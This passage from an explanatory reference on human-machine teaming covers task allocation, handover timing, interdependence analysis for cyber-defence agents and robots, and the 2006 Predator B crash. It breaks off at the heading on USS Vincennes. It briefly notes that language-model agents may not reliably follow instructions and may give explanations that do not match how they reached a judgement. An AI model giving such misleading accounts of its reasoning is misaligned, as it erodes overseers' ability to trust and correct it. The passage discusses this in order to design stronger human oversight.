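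*Incorporating a 'ladder of trust' into dynamic Allocation of Function* (2024) extends the idea to groups of agents. Four simulated agents search a maze, each keeping one hand on the left or right wall. Red patches are tokens that specialised agents can collect but traps for the others. The scenario is a deliberately simplified version of security patrols and military searches. Reallocation suits it well because an agent that finds a token needs to pass on little more than the token's location, whereas an analyst who suspects that an intruder is preparing a larger attack has much more to explain.

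A related approach, mixed-initiative interaction, lets either the person or the machine step in at any time with whatever it does best. Johnson and colleagues see this as an advance because both can work in parallel, but they object that in practice it still focuses on who has which task and who may act, and less on what the two need from each other while they work.

### What an allocation changes

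The most general objection to task allocation is that it assumes a machine can replace a person in one part of the work without changing the rest. Researchers call this assumption the substitution myth. Sidney Dekker and David Woods wrote about it in 2002, and the National Academies committee lists them among the critics who object that levels of automation treat people and machines as interchangeable. Johnson and colleagues argue that automating part of a task forces the people around it to depend on one another in new ways.

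The report that contains Fitts's list also describes a good example, although it involves new furniture instead of automation. Air traffic controllers tracked flights on progress boards, and many disliked a new design. In most centres, the new boards stood where the assistant could no longer see what the controller was doing. The assistant therefore could not help with many important parts of the work and learned little about the controller's job. The group expected that the authorities might soon have to open special schools to teach what assistants had previously learned by watching. Watching the controller was probably never on anyone's list of tasks, so a designer working from such a list would not have known that the new boards would prevent it.

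If an agent takes over the first reading of intelligence reports, the junior officer who used to read them may learn less about the enemy. Colleagues who used to ask that officer questions will have to find the answers elsewhere. Faster reading may be worth this loss, but the designer should know about it before deciding whether to hand over the task.

Another objection is that the parts of a problem may affect each other. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale of automation levels for "a single elemental decisive step", but researchers later applied it to whole activities involving many people and machines. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

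Johnson and colleagues show that whether a machine counts as fully autonomous depends heavily on how broadly the designer defines its task. Almost any machine qualifies if the task is small enough. In the Urban Challenge, a race for driverless cars organised by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, some cars could follow a road but could not cope with traffic. They failed the task of driving the course, but would have counted as fully autonomous if the task had been to follow an empty road.

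A designer can make a task look easy to hand over by defining it narrowly, but this may only move the difficulty to someone else. Suppose a planner chooses a supply route while an agent works out where to put the fuel. Just as the agent finishes a fuel plan for the northern route, the planner abandons that route because a bridge is damaged. The planner then prefers a southern route, but it is too long for the trucks unless the agent moves a fuel depot. Each can complete a well-defined task and still produce a result the other can't use. They would do better to compare possible routes and depots before either has finished.

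Choices about automation also limit how people can intervene. In the original version of the scale, Sheridan and Verplank drew arrows between what the person does and what the computer does. The person can ask for options, tell the computer to select one, approve the action and ask what happened. The computer finds the options, selects one, acts and reports. Johnson and colleagues point out that this already makes the person a supervisor, because only the person can start the exchange. They also note that the person is supposed to have time to stop the action, but the scheme has no stop command.

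If the computer goes straight from finding options to selecting one, without waiting for a request, the person can no longer redirect the selection before it happens and no longer sees the other options. The person therefore loses more control than the apparently small increase in the computer's independence suggests. Whoever filters the options may have more influence over the result than whoever makes the final choice, although the scale places filtering at a lower level.

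The Defense Science Board, a group of outside experts who advise the Department of Defense, brought these objections to the Pentagon in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). In a briefing on its recommendations, the board told the department to "abandon efforts to define levels of autonomy" and develop a reference framework instead. It complained that work on levels focused on the computer at the expense of the collaboration between the computer and its operator.

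ClearanceJobs' *Unmanned systems missions uncoordinated hindered by design* (2012) lists the three parts of the proposed framework as cognitive echelon, mission timelines and human-machine system trade spaces. Roughly, designers should consider who uses the system at each level of command, how the work changes during a mission, and what they lose in one feature by improving another. With this framework, designers can ask better questions than they could with a ten-point scale, but they still have to find the answers.

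The Federation of American Scientists' *Greater Autonomy for Unmanned Military Systems Urged* reports that the board thought the department was using too little autonomy and wanted it to use more, and more aggressively. According to ClearanceJobs, the board blamed slow progress mainly on poor design, badly coordinated research, and the hurried use of unmanned systems without enough resources or training.

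The National Academies committee sides with David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who defended levels of automation against critics in separate 2018 papers. In their view, the levels give a precise meaning to the vague term "semi-autonomous" and let researchers test how automation affects people. The levels can also change during the work, so they need not imply a fixed allocation of tasks. And designers have to decide how much to automate, whatever they think of the scale.

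This defence is right about the decision over the server. Somebody has to choose whether the system waits for the analyst's approval or acts unless the analyst objects, and the scale makes that choice clear. The defence is less convincing as a reply to the objection about interaction. Of two systems at level 5, one could show the analyst the evidence as it arrives, while the other shows only a request for approval. The scale gives both the same level, although an analyst could contribute much more to the first. Designers can sensibly use levels to specify authority, but they need something else to establish whether they can separate the work.

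### Four conditions for a clean handover

The objections suggest four conditions that a task should meet before a designer relies on a clean handover. They are this reference's own reconstruction of the argument, and nobody has tested them as a method:

1. Someone can state where the task starts and when it is finished.
2. Whoever has the task can write down its current state in a form that the receiver can use.
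3. The receiver can pick up the task before the situation changes.
4. Nobody else needs the unfinished work.

The first condition rules out vague instructions such as "keep an eye on the northern sector". An agent may follow it for days while its user believes it is watching for something else. By contrast, reporting every vehicle that crosses a particular bridge between dusk and dawn is a task with a clear start and end.

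The second condition requires background knowledge as well as a complete record. Fitts describes a control tower where a newcomer would have found about 99% of the radio messages from aircraft unintelligible. The controller understood them easily because he already knew which aircraft were nearby and what they were likely to ask for. Air Force research from the period estimated that 75% to 90% of the content of such messages was redundant. If the controller had fallen ill, a newcomer could not have taken over, even with a perfect transcript.

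The third condition depends on the receiver as much as on the task. A program that already has the data can take over almost at once, as the collision avoidance system does, but a person who takes over from a program may first have to find out what it was doing and why. Designers should therefore not assume that a handover that works in one direction will work in the other.

The fourth condition is the easiest to overlook because the people who need unfinished work may not be part of the handover. In the earlier river-crossing example, the agent could pass its search to the analyst correctly without anyone telling the planner, who also relied on the early results.

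Three jobs from cyber defence show how the conditions work. The third has two rows because deciding to isolate a server is different from isolating it.

| Task | Clear start and end | State can be written down | Receiver can start in time | Nobody needs the unfinished work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting traffic against a watchlist | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| Judging an attacker's intent | No | In part | Often not | No |
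| Deciding whether to isolate a server | Yes | In part | Depends on the attacker | No |
| Isolating the server once someone has ordered it | Yes | Yes | Usually | Usually |

Sorting traffic against a watchlist is a nearly ideal task to hand over. The agent compares the addresses in each record with the list and tags the record. If the agent fails halfway through a batch, another can continue from the last tagged record. Keeping the list up to date does not meet the fourth condition, because the entries come from investigations that are still under way.

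Judging an attacker's intent does not fully meet any of the conditions. The judgement has no natural end, because the attacker may change aims in response to the defence. An analyst can write down the evidence and her main hypothesis, but probably not every possibility she has partly ruled out. Her colleagues can't wait for a final answer, as the attack on the power companies showed.

A better record would make part of this judgement easier to pass on. In *Sol*, Bradshaw, Carvalho and colleagues (2012) describe the Sol system's prototype shared log for this purpose, where analysts and agents could record lines of inquiry, including "blind alleys" that had led nowhere. A colleague who reads about a blind alley does not need to explore it again, but she still has to decide whether the reasons for abandoning it hold after the attacker's latest move.

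Isolating a server is a well-defined task once someone has given the order. The agent cuts the connections, checks that they are closed and reports back. Deciding whether to isolate it is harder. The server may support an operation that cannot stop for an hour. Cutting it off also shows the attacker that somebody has noticed the intrusion, and may end the activity that another analyst is studying. The person who decides needs to know what the analyst and the people running the operation are doing, and they need to know that she is considering isolating the server.

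It would be better to let the agent carry out the isolation and keep the decision with someone in contact with the people it affects, even though the last row alone might make the agent seem ready to take over the whole job. When a condition fails for another task, a designer can likewise separate the part that can be handed over from the part that needs continuing contact.

### When the handover takes too long

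The third condition is partly a matter of arithmetic. In an example with invented numbers, an agent has been tracking an intruder on a military network. At 14:00 it reaches the limit of its authority and asks an analyst to take over. The intruder will move to another server at 14:05.

The analyst has been working on something else, so she needs six minutes to catch up on what the intruder has done, what the agent has tried and which machines are at risk. She finishes at 14:06 and takes another two minutes to isolate the server. She has done everything correctly, but the intruder left at 14:05. Her information was out of date before she had finished gathering it, so she may need still longer to find out where the intruder has gone.

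A colleague has followed the agent's work from the start. He needs one minute to check the latest events and two to isolate the server, so he finishes at 14:03, with two minutes to spare. He acts no faster than the analyst and finishes sooner only because of what he already knew when the request arrived.

In general, the time to rebuild a picture of the situation plus the time to act must be shorter than the time before the situation changes. The analyst needs 6 + 2 = 8 minutes but has only 5. Isolating the server faster would not be enough, because rebuilding the picture alone takes her 6 minutes. She would need to rebuild it in less than three minutes, or the agent would have to ask for help more than three minutes earlier. But an agent that asks earlier will also ask more often when nothing is wrong.

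The six minutes are fictional, but Fitts's group long ago concluded that a person can't make intelligent decisions in an emergency without understanding the air traffic at that moment and shortly before. The National Academies committee describes a related finding called the lumberjack effect, in which more automation improves performance when everything works but may worsen it when something fails, because people have come to depend on the automation. If the agent handled most intrusions without help, the analyst would have had little practice and little reason to follow them.

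Following an agent's work also takes time. An analyst who spent ten minutes of every hour keeping up with one agent could follow six agents and do nothing else. A unit that runs dozens of agents has to choose which ones to follow. It might follow an agent that can disconnect servers but not one that sorts a watchlist.

The unit could also avoid the handover by letting the agent isolate the server itself. The committee accepts that software may sometimes have to act because people are too slow, for example in cybersecurity. It adds that the people overseeing the software then need an especially clear view of what it is doing. Someone would have to decide in advance which servers the agent may disconnect, since there will be no time to discuss this at 14:00.

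### Whether handovers still make sense

All this could support the strong claim that handovers make no sense when people and agents work closely together on a changing problem. It could also support a weaker claim, that a handover is one form of coordination among several and designers are wrong to use it for everything.

The timing example partly supports the strong claim. If nobody has followed the agent's work, even a well-written summary will help only if an analyst can absorb it in less than three minutes. Judging an attacker's intent falls so far short of the conditions for handing over a task that a designer should not plan to pass it back and forth.

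As a general rule, however, the strong claim is wrong, and Sol is good evidence against it. Bradshaw and colleagues wanted analysts and agents to work together closely, but they still have agents take over tedious and fast-moving chores. The agents tag connections, pick out addresses from online chat and look up details about them. They also keep working on an investigation when analysts are unavailable, which would be impossible if every part of it needed constant contact with them. Sol's prototype warning to a power company was also a handover, because it was an agent carrying the tools the company would need to continue the work.

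A round-the-clock centre must hand investigations from one shift to the next, even those that fail most of the four conditions. Analysts may lose something at each handover, but without it the investigation would stop when somebody went home. A task that fails a condition can therefore sometimes still be handed over, but the designer should expect a loss and do something about it.

Even Johnson and colleagues, who criticise levels of autonomy, accept that designers can often divide taskwork reasonably by looking at what each member can do, but they object to designing teamwork the same way. They also observe that great teams differ from good ones in how well they support soft interdependence, the help that members could do without. This observation is not an experimental result, but it is consistent with the weak claim. A team can hand over some work cleanly and still benefit when members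 tell each other what they notice.

A defender of task allocation could reply that all this calls for allocating tasks early and more carefully. The National Academies committee, citing Karen Feigh and Amy Pritchett (2014) among others, calls the choice of which level of automation to use at which time a major design decision. It also cites them on the need to manage sudden increases in workload and avoid badly timed interruptions. If designers put off these questions until the system is in use, the people using it may be too busy to answer them.

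According to the committee, Emilie Roth and colleagues (2019) want methods that help designers study the demands of the work, explore different ways of distributing it, examine how people and machines depend on each other in both routine and unexpected conditions, and compare the resulting teams. This version of allocation avoids much of the earlier criticism because designers study these dependencies before settling on a distribution. However, the committee finds that few methods exist for such detailed analysis, so a project can't simply adopt an established one.

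People can decide early without deciding every detail. In an approach called Playbook, a person chooses from a set of prepared "plays", as a sports team does. Each play divides a job into parts but leaves some choices to the person who calls it or the machine that carries it out. The committee reports that this reduced people's workload in studies, even in situations the plays weren't designed for. It also says that researchers had not yet combined the approach with more advanced AI, so the results may not apply to agents that use language models.

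Under the collective obligations that Bradshaw and colleagues planned for Sol, agents would have divided a shared job among themselves, so less would have been decided in advance. This might cope better with the loss of an agent during an attack, but the plan was unfinished and so offers little evidence against deciding in advance. Someone would still have to give the group its responsibility and set limits on how it organises itself.

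The weak claim still holds, and so does most of the case for early allocation. The two are compatible if the designer assigns people to follow the agents' work as well as assigning tasks. In the timing example, the colleague succeeded because he had followed the agent's work before anyone needed him. If the unit had waited until 14:00 to choose someone, that person would have needed the same six minutes to catch up. The design should therefore specify who follows which agent and what that person may do without asking, as well as who sorts the watchlist.

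## Designing the team around who depends on whom

Before designers can decide who should follow which agent, they have to know who needs what from whom at each step of the work. Interdependence analysis is a method for finding this out. Matt Johnson and his colleagues developed it, mainly for people working with robots, at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, where Sol also began. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) complain that research on teamwork tends to give engineers lists of good qualities, such as clear roles and effective communication. The lists may be right, but a programmer can't build a screen or a control from them.

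In outline, the designer takes six steps:

1. Describe the work without naming who does it.
2. For each part of the work, list who could perform it and who could help.
3. Rate how well each of them could do so.
4. Look for combinations of ratings that reveal a dependence.
5. Choose which dependences to support, and write down what each member must be able to see, expect and change.
6. Trace the different routes by which the team could finish the work, and check what happens when something fails.

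### Describing the work

A designer who starts by writing "the agent monitors the traffic" has assigned the task before analysing it. In *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), researchers at the same institute avoid this by drawing a joint activity graph, a diagram that describes the work and that software can execute. The graph deliberately leaves out the team and its strategy, so it still applies when a member leaves or takes over another job.

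The designer divides the overall activity into smaller ones until more detail would not be useful. Where the designer stops affects who can help. A person can usually grab an object unaided, so "grab" can remain a single step. A robot may need someone to tell it where the object is or from which side to approach, and nobody can offer that help if the graph contains only "grab". In a cyber unit, a single step called "investigate the alert" would also hide the points where one team member could help another.

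Formally, an activity is a tuple (*J*, *s*, *I*, *O*, *B*). *J* is the set of smaller activities inside it, *I* is the information it needs, and *O* is what it produces. The bindings, *B*, connect one activity's output to another's input. The synthesis function, *s*, combines the results of the smaller activities into the result of the whole. In the researchers' example, going to lunch consists of eating and paying, and *s* requires both to succeed. If it required only one, eating without paying would complete the activity.

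Steps can run at the same time unless something prevents it, for example because one needs another's output. The designer also chooses whether every step must succeed or only one. Together these choices give four common ways to combine steps, here with invented examples:

| | One after another | At the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Every step must succeed | Find the machine's address, then use it to find the owner | Check the outside address's reputation and the machine's recent logins |
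| One success is enough | Phone the duty officer, and try the radio if nobody answers | Search two archives for an earlier case, and stop when either search finds one |

The team also needs a rule for combining results when several members do the same task separately. If two analysts each judge whether some traffic is hostile, the unit could act when either one flags it or only when both do. Acting on a single warning would catch more attacks but raise more false alarms.

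Unlike a list of tasks, the bindings help determine who needs a new piece of information. Under the researchers' rule, information is relevant to an activity in progress if it matches one of that activity's inputs, or an input of another activity whose result the first one uses. Suppose one drone is following a route when another detects a new obstacle. Following the route requires only the route, but planning it required the positions of obstacles, so the first drone should receive the new obstacle's position.

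The rule covers only information that somebody has listed as an input. In the earlier example of the damaged bridge, a program would alert the supply planner only if the designer had listed bridge conditions as an input to route planning. An analyst who knows what the planner is doing can notice the connection without such a list.

### Rating who can do the work and who can help

Each member takes a turn in the table as the performer, who does the main part of a step, while the designer considers how the others could support them. The ratings cover everything the step requires, including knowledge, skill and time. A robot that takes a minute to fetch a drink lacks the capacity to fetch one in 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues use four colours, which mean different things for performers and supporters:

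| Colour | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do the step | Could make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with full reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some of the capacity, but not enough | Must help for the step to succeed |
| Red | Has no capacity to do it | Cannot help |

A robot that recognises a coffee mug most of the time is rated yellow as a performer, and a person who could confirm what the object is would be rated yellow as a supporter. If a robot can lift 50 pounds and the object weighs more, the robot is rated orange as a performer, and the person who has to lift the other end is rated orange as a supporter.

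An orange supporter indicates hard interdependence, because the performer can't finish without help. A yellow or green supporter indicates soft interdependence, which the designer may support or ignore. A red supporter means the performer has to manage alone, so the designer should pay particular attention to any weakness in that performer.

Interdependence analysis, unlike Fitts's list, lets the designer keep more than one performer for a step. When Johnson's team needed a robot to position its hand around a hose, neither the robot's software nor its human operator was fully reliable. The team supported both options, so the operator could try to position the hand if the robot failed.

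### From a dependence to a requirement

The next step is to decide what team members need from one another. Johnson and colleagues sort these needs into three kinds. Observability means that members can see and interpret the relevant parts of one another's status and knowledge of the task and surroundings. Predictability means that members can rely on one another's actions when planning their own. Directability means that members can influence one another's behaviour through orders or milder means, such as suggestions and warnings. All three apply in both directions, so an agent may need to observe an analyst as well as be observed by one.

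A robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 thesis on remotely operated vehicles shows how a rating leads to requirements. The robot can avoid obstacles, but it can't always tell whether it could safely drive through one. This makes it yellow as a performer, and a person who can interpret the obstacle is yellow as a supporter. For the person to help, the system must meet three requirements:

- **Observability:** the person must be able to see the obstacle.
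- **Predictability:** the robot must reliably ask for help before it goes on.
- **Directability:** the person's answer must change what the robot does.

Fong met all three with a handheld computer that showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself. This may be acceptable for a robot among rocks, but the designer of a system that can disconnect a military server would have to think harder about what it should do when nobody answers.

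The designer aims to provide just enough of each quality to support the chosen relationships, since too much information can be as harmful as too little. One feature can sometimes meet several requirements. For example, a colleague can see from regular progress reports how far the work has got and when it is finished.

Addressing one dependence can create another. A blind person who needs help finding the way may use a guide dog, but then has to tell the dog where to go. Fong's robot similarly came to depend on someone being available to look at pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore have designers repeat the analysis after each change to the system.

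### An invented intrusion in five steps

Suppose a machine on a headquarters network begins sending data to an unfamiliar address at night, when one analyst and one software agent are on duty. A designer has divided the response into five steps and rated each of them in both roles. The ratings are fictional, and another unit's would differ.

| Step | Analyst performs | Agent supports | Agent performs | Analyst supports |
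|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice odd traffic | Yellow: misses events in a large flow | Yellow: catches some she has missed | Yellow: overlooks unfamiliar patterns | Yellow: tells it what is normal this week |
| Judge whether it is hostile | Yellow: may not remember similar cases | Yellow: retrieves them | Orange: does not know about every authorised test | Orange: must supply this knowledge |
| Estimate the effect on the mission | Orange: knows the operation but not every service on the machine | Orange: must list the services | Red: may not read the operation's plans | Does not apply |
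| Choose a response | Green: has the knowledge and the authority | Green: drafts options faster | Red: unit rules reserve the decision for a person | Does not apply |
| Isolate the machine | Green: can cut the connections | Green: prepares the commands | Yellow: sometimes confuses machines whose addresses have changed | Yellow: confirms the machine's identity |

The two red ratings have different causes. The agent can't estimate the effect on the mission because it lacks the necessary information. It might be able to choose a sensible response, but the unit's rules don't allow it to. Johnson and colleagues define capacity as what a member can do, and treat permissions and obligations as a separate reason for interdependence. The table combines the two for simplicity, but someone designing a real team should record which applies. Better software might fix a lack of ability, but only the unit's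 commander could remove a rule.

From these ratings the designer can derive at least five requirements:

1. The agent must be able to read the unit's calendar of maintenance and authorised tests. This makes the work of other people observable to the agent.
2. If the calendar does not explain the traffic, the agent must ask the analyst before it reaches a verdict. If she does not answer within two minutes, it must keep collecting evidence and mark the case as undecided. She can then predict what it will do while she is busy.
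3. The agent must show the original traffic records with its verdict, as well as any checks it could not complete. This makes the basis of the verdict observable.
4. The analyst must be able to change the hypothesis that the agent is investigating without stopping the search, and the agent must confirm the change within ten seconds. This makes the search directable.
5. Before isolating a machine, the agent must display its name, address and owner and wait for the analyst to confirm them. She must also be able to reverse the action with one command. This requirement combines all three qualities.

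An engineer can test each of these rules. If the requirement were only that the agent "communicate effectively", the engineer would have to guess what to build and the tester would have to guess whether it worked. In Sol, the obligation policies could have enforced several of these rules.

In the third step, the agent should also be required to show when somebody last checked each entry in its list of services. The analyst can't estimate the effect on the mission without that list, and an old list might omit the service that matters.

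### Counting the ways through

If every step has one fixed performer, the team has only one workflow. In the example, either member can perform three of the five steps: noticing the traffic, judging it and isolating the machine. This gives the team 2 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 8 workflows. On a quiet night, the analyst might judge the traffic herself and let the agent isolate the machine. During a wave of alerts, the agent might make the first judgement with her help.

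All eight workflows need the analyst to estimate the effect on the mission and choose a response, so none of them works if she leaves the room. They also all fail if the agent fails, because she no longer has the list of services. The unit could reduce these risks by giving a second officer authority to respond and by keeping a copy of the list that people can read without the agent.

A performer may work with or without optional help, such as the analyst's advice about what is normal this week. If the designer counts these as separate workflows, the ratings allow 4 × 3 × 1 × 2 × 4 = 96 workflows. No unit will rehearse all of them, so the designer still has to choose which to support and which to test.

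### Evidence from robots

The best-known use of the method is in the institute's entry for DARPA's 2013 Virtual Robotics Challenge, where Johnson and colleagues based their overall design on it. Each of the 26 qualifying teams remotely controlled a simulated humanoid robot, with a network delay of at least half a second. The robot had to walk over mud, hills and debris, drive a car, and attach a hose to a spigot and turn a valve.

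The team used the analysis of who could help with each task to decide what not to build. An operator could easily recognise the hose, so the team did not write software for that. Because of the delay, an operator could do little to help the robot balance, so the team put a lot of effort into making its walking reliable. These choices saved time in a project that lasted only nine months.

The team made an instructive mistake when it tried to automate grasping and lifting the hose by recording a successful sequence of actions and replaying it. The robot couldn't verify its own grasp, and the operator had no chance to check it during the replay. After many failures, the team let the operator preview each action and play the sequence one step at a time. This was still too fragile, because any error meant abandoning the sequence and recording a new one. The team then let the operator change, repeat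 or skip an action. In the method's terms, the team first added observability and predictability, and then directability.

In five attempts at the hose task, the team used about 50 of these sequences and ran only half of them without intervening. Eight failed, and the team recovered from all eight. The operator could also move the robot's arms in two ways. The operator gave 99% of arm commands through a virtual arm on the screen, which was easy to use. The other 1% controlled individual joints, but without them the team would have failed three of the five attempts. A designer who looked only at how often people used each feature might have removed joint control.

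The institute's team won with 52 out of 60 points, and the runner-up scored 39. Both teams' robots fell 12 times, so the winners' success did not come from avoiding falls. Johnson, Shrewsbury and colleagues (2017) report in *Team IHMC's Lessons Learned from the DARPA Robotics Challenge* that the team finished first or second in each of the challenge's three phases, so luck in a single event is unlikely to explain the win.

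However, a competition compares whole teams. The institute may have had better programmers, a better operator or better walking software, and nobody ran the same team without the method. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that a creative designer could have invented the same features without it. They claim that the method makes such inventions easier to repeat and gives designers criteria for judging them. This is plausible, but the results do not test it.

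Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues at the institute have also studied the underlying idea in a more controlled setting, using Blocks World for Teams, which turns a classic planning problem into a task for several members. In one experiment they increased the machines' autonomy without addressing interdependence, and in another they addressed soft interdependence. Such experiments can show whether interdependence affects performance, but to show that the analysis leads to better systems, researchers would have to compare designers who used it with designers who did not.

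*Interdependence design principles in practice* reports a separate trial of the joint activity graph, in which drones and stationary ground systems played a modified game of capture the flag. The same graph worked for teams of 5 to 23 machines. When an opponent disabled the drones going for the flag, others detected that no machine was doing the job and took it over. The researchers report that the teams did at least as well as centrally controlled ones and coped better with lost communications and members.

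They also describe a failure in which a drone carrying a mine abandoned that job to go for the flag. It was still holding the mine, so it kept trying and failing to pick up the flag. The drone had correctly recognised what the team needed next but had no procedure for ending its previous task. An agent that drops one investigation for a more urgent one could similarly leave work half-finished, such as a change to a firewall.

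The drone teams included no people, so the trial is weak evidence of whether analysts and agents would coordinate as well. Software can accurately report which part of a graph it is executing, but an analyst who has begun to suspect something else may not update the graph.

### The costs of the method and of coordination

Coordination takes attention away from the rest of the work. The researchers compare two ways for someone to find out when a colleague has finished with a hammer. Watching requires nothing of the colleague but occupies the person waiting. Asking for a message frees both to do other things, but the colleague has to remember to send it. In a cyber unit, the designer has to choose between watching and messages for every agent an analyst might follow.

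The fifth requirement in the invented case illustrates the trade-off. Suppose the agent isolates 40 machines a day and the analyst takes 30 seconds to confirm each one, or 20 minutes a day. Suppose also that the agent picks the wrong machine once in 200 times, or once every five days. If each mistake takes an hour to repair, the confirmations save at most 12 minutes a day and take 20. The designer could reasonably drop the requirement for ordinary office computers.

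Wrongly isolating a machine that supports an operation, however, could do far more than an hour's damage. If only five of the 40 support an operation, confirming those takes two and a half minutes a day. The designer might keep requiring confirmation for those five and let the agent isolate the others without it.

Johnson's team accepted a similar trade-off in the robotics challenge. DARPA penalised the use of bandwidth to encourage autonomous robots, and the team was willing to lose points to keep its operator involved. It still scored 95 for saving bandwidth, compared with 99 for the best of the nine teams in the published results. Close cooperation may therefore need less bandwidth than designers fear if they choose carefully what to send.

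Another weakness is that the ratings are judgements. Yellow covers both an agent that is right 99% of the time and one that is right 70% of the time, and two designers may disagree about either. Designers can partly solve this by writing the agent's error rate beside the colour, if it has been measured. The ratings also go out of date. Johnson and colleagues say the table has to develop along with the system, and a unit that replaces its agent's underlying model should rate the agent again.

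Large teams make the table unwieldy. With two members it needs four columns of ratings, because each member takes a turn as performer while the other supports. With 12 members it needs 144 columns (12 × 12), and even five steps would need 720 ratings. Designers can use one column for a role such as "analyst" instead of one for each person. This saves work but hides differences, for example between an analyst with ten years' experience and one on her first night shift.

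Reusable patterns could save more effort, and the researchers behind the joint activity graph expect a fairly small set to cover a broad range of activities. In their game, all but one of the functions that combined the results of smaller steps were standard logical operators such as "and" and "or". A cyber unit might define one pattern for asking before an action that is hard to reverse, and use it wherever an agent can disconnect, delete or block something. A pattern can still be wrong for a particular case, so the designer has to check it against the ratings.

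### When the agent uses a language model

The method assumes that the designer knows roughly what each member can do and how it will behave. That is harder to know for language models, which may fail in cases that look very similar to ones they handled correctly. A yellow rating may be accurate on average but give the analyst little idea of when to check.

Since language models do not reliably follow written instructions, a separate program like Sol's policy software should block any command to isolate a machine until the analyst confirms it. The agent's proposals may still be unpredictable, but the analyst can rely on it not to isolate a machine without her confirmation.

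A convincing explanation may make an agent seem more observable than it is. When an analyst asks a language model why it judged some traffic hostile, the model generates more text, which may not match the process that produced the judgement. An independent log of the agent's searches would be firmer evidence, like the Companion's screenshots in the university study, though it would show what the agent looked at and not why it reached its conclusion.

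Tong (2026) gives explanations a central role in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, a review of 60 years of research on collaboration between people and AI. In Tong's account, AI that can explain itself helps people and machines adapt to each other and so develop shared mental models, a common understanding of the work and of one another. But if the explanations are unreliable, the analyst may develop a mistaken picture of the agent and become more confident in it. A designer who relies on this process should first test whether reading the explanations makes analysts better at predicting when the agent is wrong.

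Tong also finds that people and AI tend to show "negative synergy" in tasks that involve judgement or decisions, meaning roughly that combining them makes the result worse. This is a problem for the yellow ratings, which are based on the assumption that a second opinion improves reliability. If the analyst reads the agent's verdict before looking at the traffic, she may repeat its mistake. The designer could have her record a first impression before she sees the verdict, though this would take more of her time.

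More capable agents can need less help with some steps and still need to work closely with people. Johnson and Vera (2019) argue in *No AI Is an Island* that the more intelligent a system is, the more it needs collaborative skills. In the invented case, suppose the unit lets a better agent read the operation's plans, so that it can estimate the effect on the mission by itself. The number of workflows rises from 8 to 16, and the agent no longer needs the analyst for that step. But she still has to choose the response, and to do that well she now needs to know what the agent assumed about the operation.

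## Preparing for the handovers that remain

However well people and agents support one another, work still changes hands. Analysts go home, agents reach the limit of what they may do, and data links fail. A subordinate passes a decision up to a commander, and a unit replaces one agent with another. A designer can't know when most of these moments will come, but can list them in advance and work out what each is likely to lose:

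| Occasion | What must pass across | What tends to get lost | How the loss shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A shift ends | Open investigations, the current hypothesis, and promises to other people | Half-excluded possibilities, and worries too vague to write down | The next shift repeats searches or treats a guess as a fact |
| An agent reaches its limit | Its goal, what it has already changed, and how long the person has | The reasons for its last few steps | The person asks basic questions while time runs out |
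| A link fails | Instructions that still make sense without contact | Anything that changed after the last update | The machine correctly follows out-of-date orders |
| A decision goes up the chain | The recommendation, the evidence and the doubts | The doubts | The senior officer agrees quickly and asks for nothing more |
| One agent replaces another | Unfinished tasks, permissions, and instructions that users have added | What people had learned about the old agent's mistakes | Results change although nobody changed the instructions |

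After a link fails, nobody can hand anything over. The machine has only the instructions it received earlier, so somebody has to keep them current while the link works, even though this seems unnecessary at the time.

Replacing an agent is harder than it looks, even though software can copy files completely. Analysts at the university security centre had rewritten the Companion's instructions to suit their own work, and a different model may follow the same instructions differently. They had also learned which of the old agent's verdicts to doubt, and that knowledge is not in any file.

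Three military and border-patrol accidents show such losses in detail. They involved aircraft and missiles rather than staff work, but official investigators reconstructed them closely enough to distinguish a bad handover from bad supervision.

### The Predator B near Nogales, 2006

On the night of 25 April 2006, US Customs and Border Protection was flying a Predator B, a large uncrewed aircraft, from a ground station in Arizona. The pilot, who worked for the manufacturer, General Atomics, sat at one of two nearly identical consoles, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other.

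The National Transportation Safety Board's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) describes two consoles, one for the pilot and one for the camera, on which the same lever did different jobs. On the pilot's console, pushing the lever forward supplied fuel to the engine and moving it to the middle cut the fuel off. On the camera console, it adjusted the camera's iris and normally stayed in the middle. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console, where the lever would then control the fuel.

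When the pilot's console froze, he switched to a second console without consulting the checklist, which calls for matching the levers on the two consoles first. Control of the aircraft transferred correctly, but the second console's lever was in the middle position, which cut off fuel to the engine.

He saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The second console's main display was not showing engine data, which a camera operator doesn't use, and the system sounded the same tone for every fault. He could not easily tell whether this console had frozen too. Recorded data later indicated that the console was working and that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly. Instead he sent the aircraft onto its lost-link route, a path it flies by itself when it loses contact. Without engine power, it sank too low for the ground station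 to reach it and crashed within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt.

The NTSB gave two probable causes: the pilot did not use the checklist, and no flight instructor was present, although the pilot was approved to fly the aircraft only with one there. It also cited repeated console failures that nobody had resolved, poor maintenance by the manufacturer, and weak oversight by the border agency. The mismatched lever was a handover failure, while the missing instructor and the tolerated console failures were failures of supervision.

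The order of blame is debatable. In July 2004, the crew of a very similar Coast Guard aircraft had switched positions and accidentally cut off the fuel in the same way, though they managed to restart the engine. A design that has already led one crew to make this mistake will probably lead another to make it, so it seems harsh to put the pilot's omission first. The NTSB itself wrote that giving one lever two functions could create an unsafe condition.

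After the crash, the proposed remedy was to block the transfer whenever the levers were in different positions. The same idea works for software agents. If an analyst takes over an agent's search, the system can compare her settings with the agent's and block the switch until they match. It should also show which setting differs, because someone with a frozen console has little time to look for it.

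The investigators also found that pilots did not know where the aircraft would initially go if it lost contact. One pilot had entered an altitude for the lost-link route at take-off but had not raised it when the aircraft flew into an area that required a higher one. The border agency had also changed some of these routes without telling air traffic controllers.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

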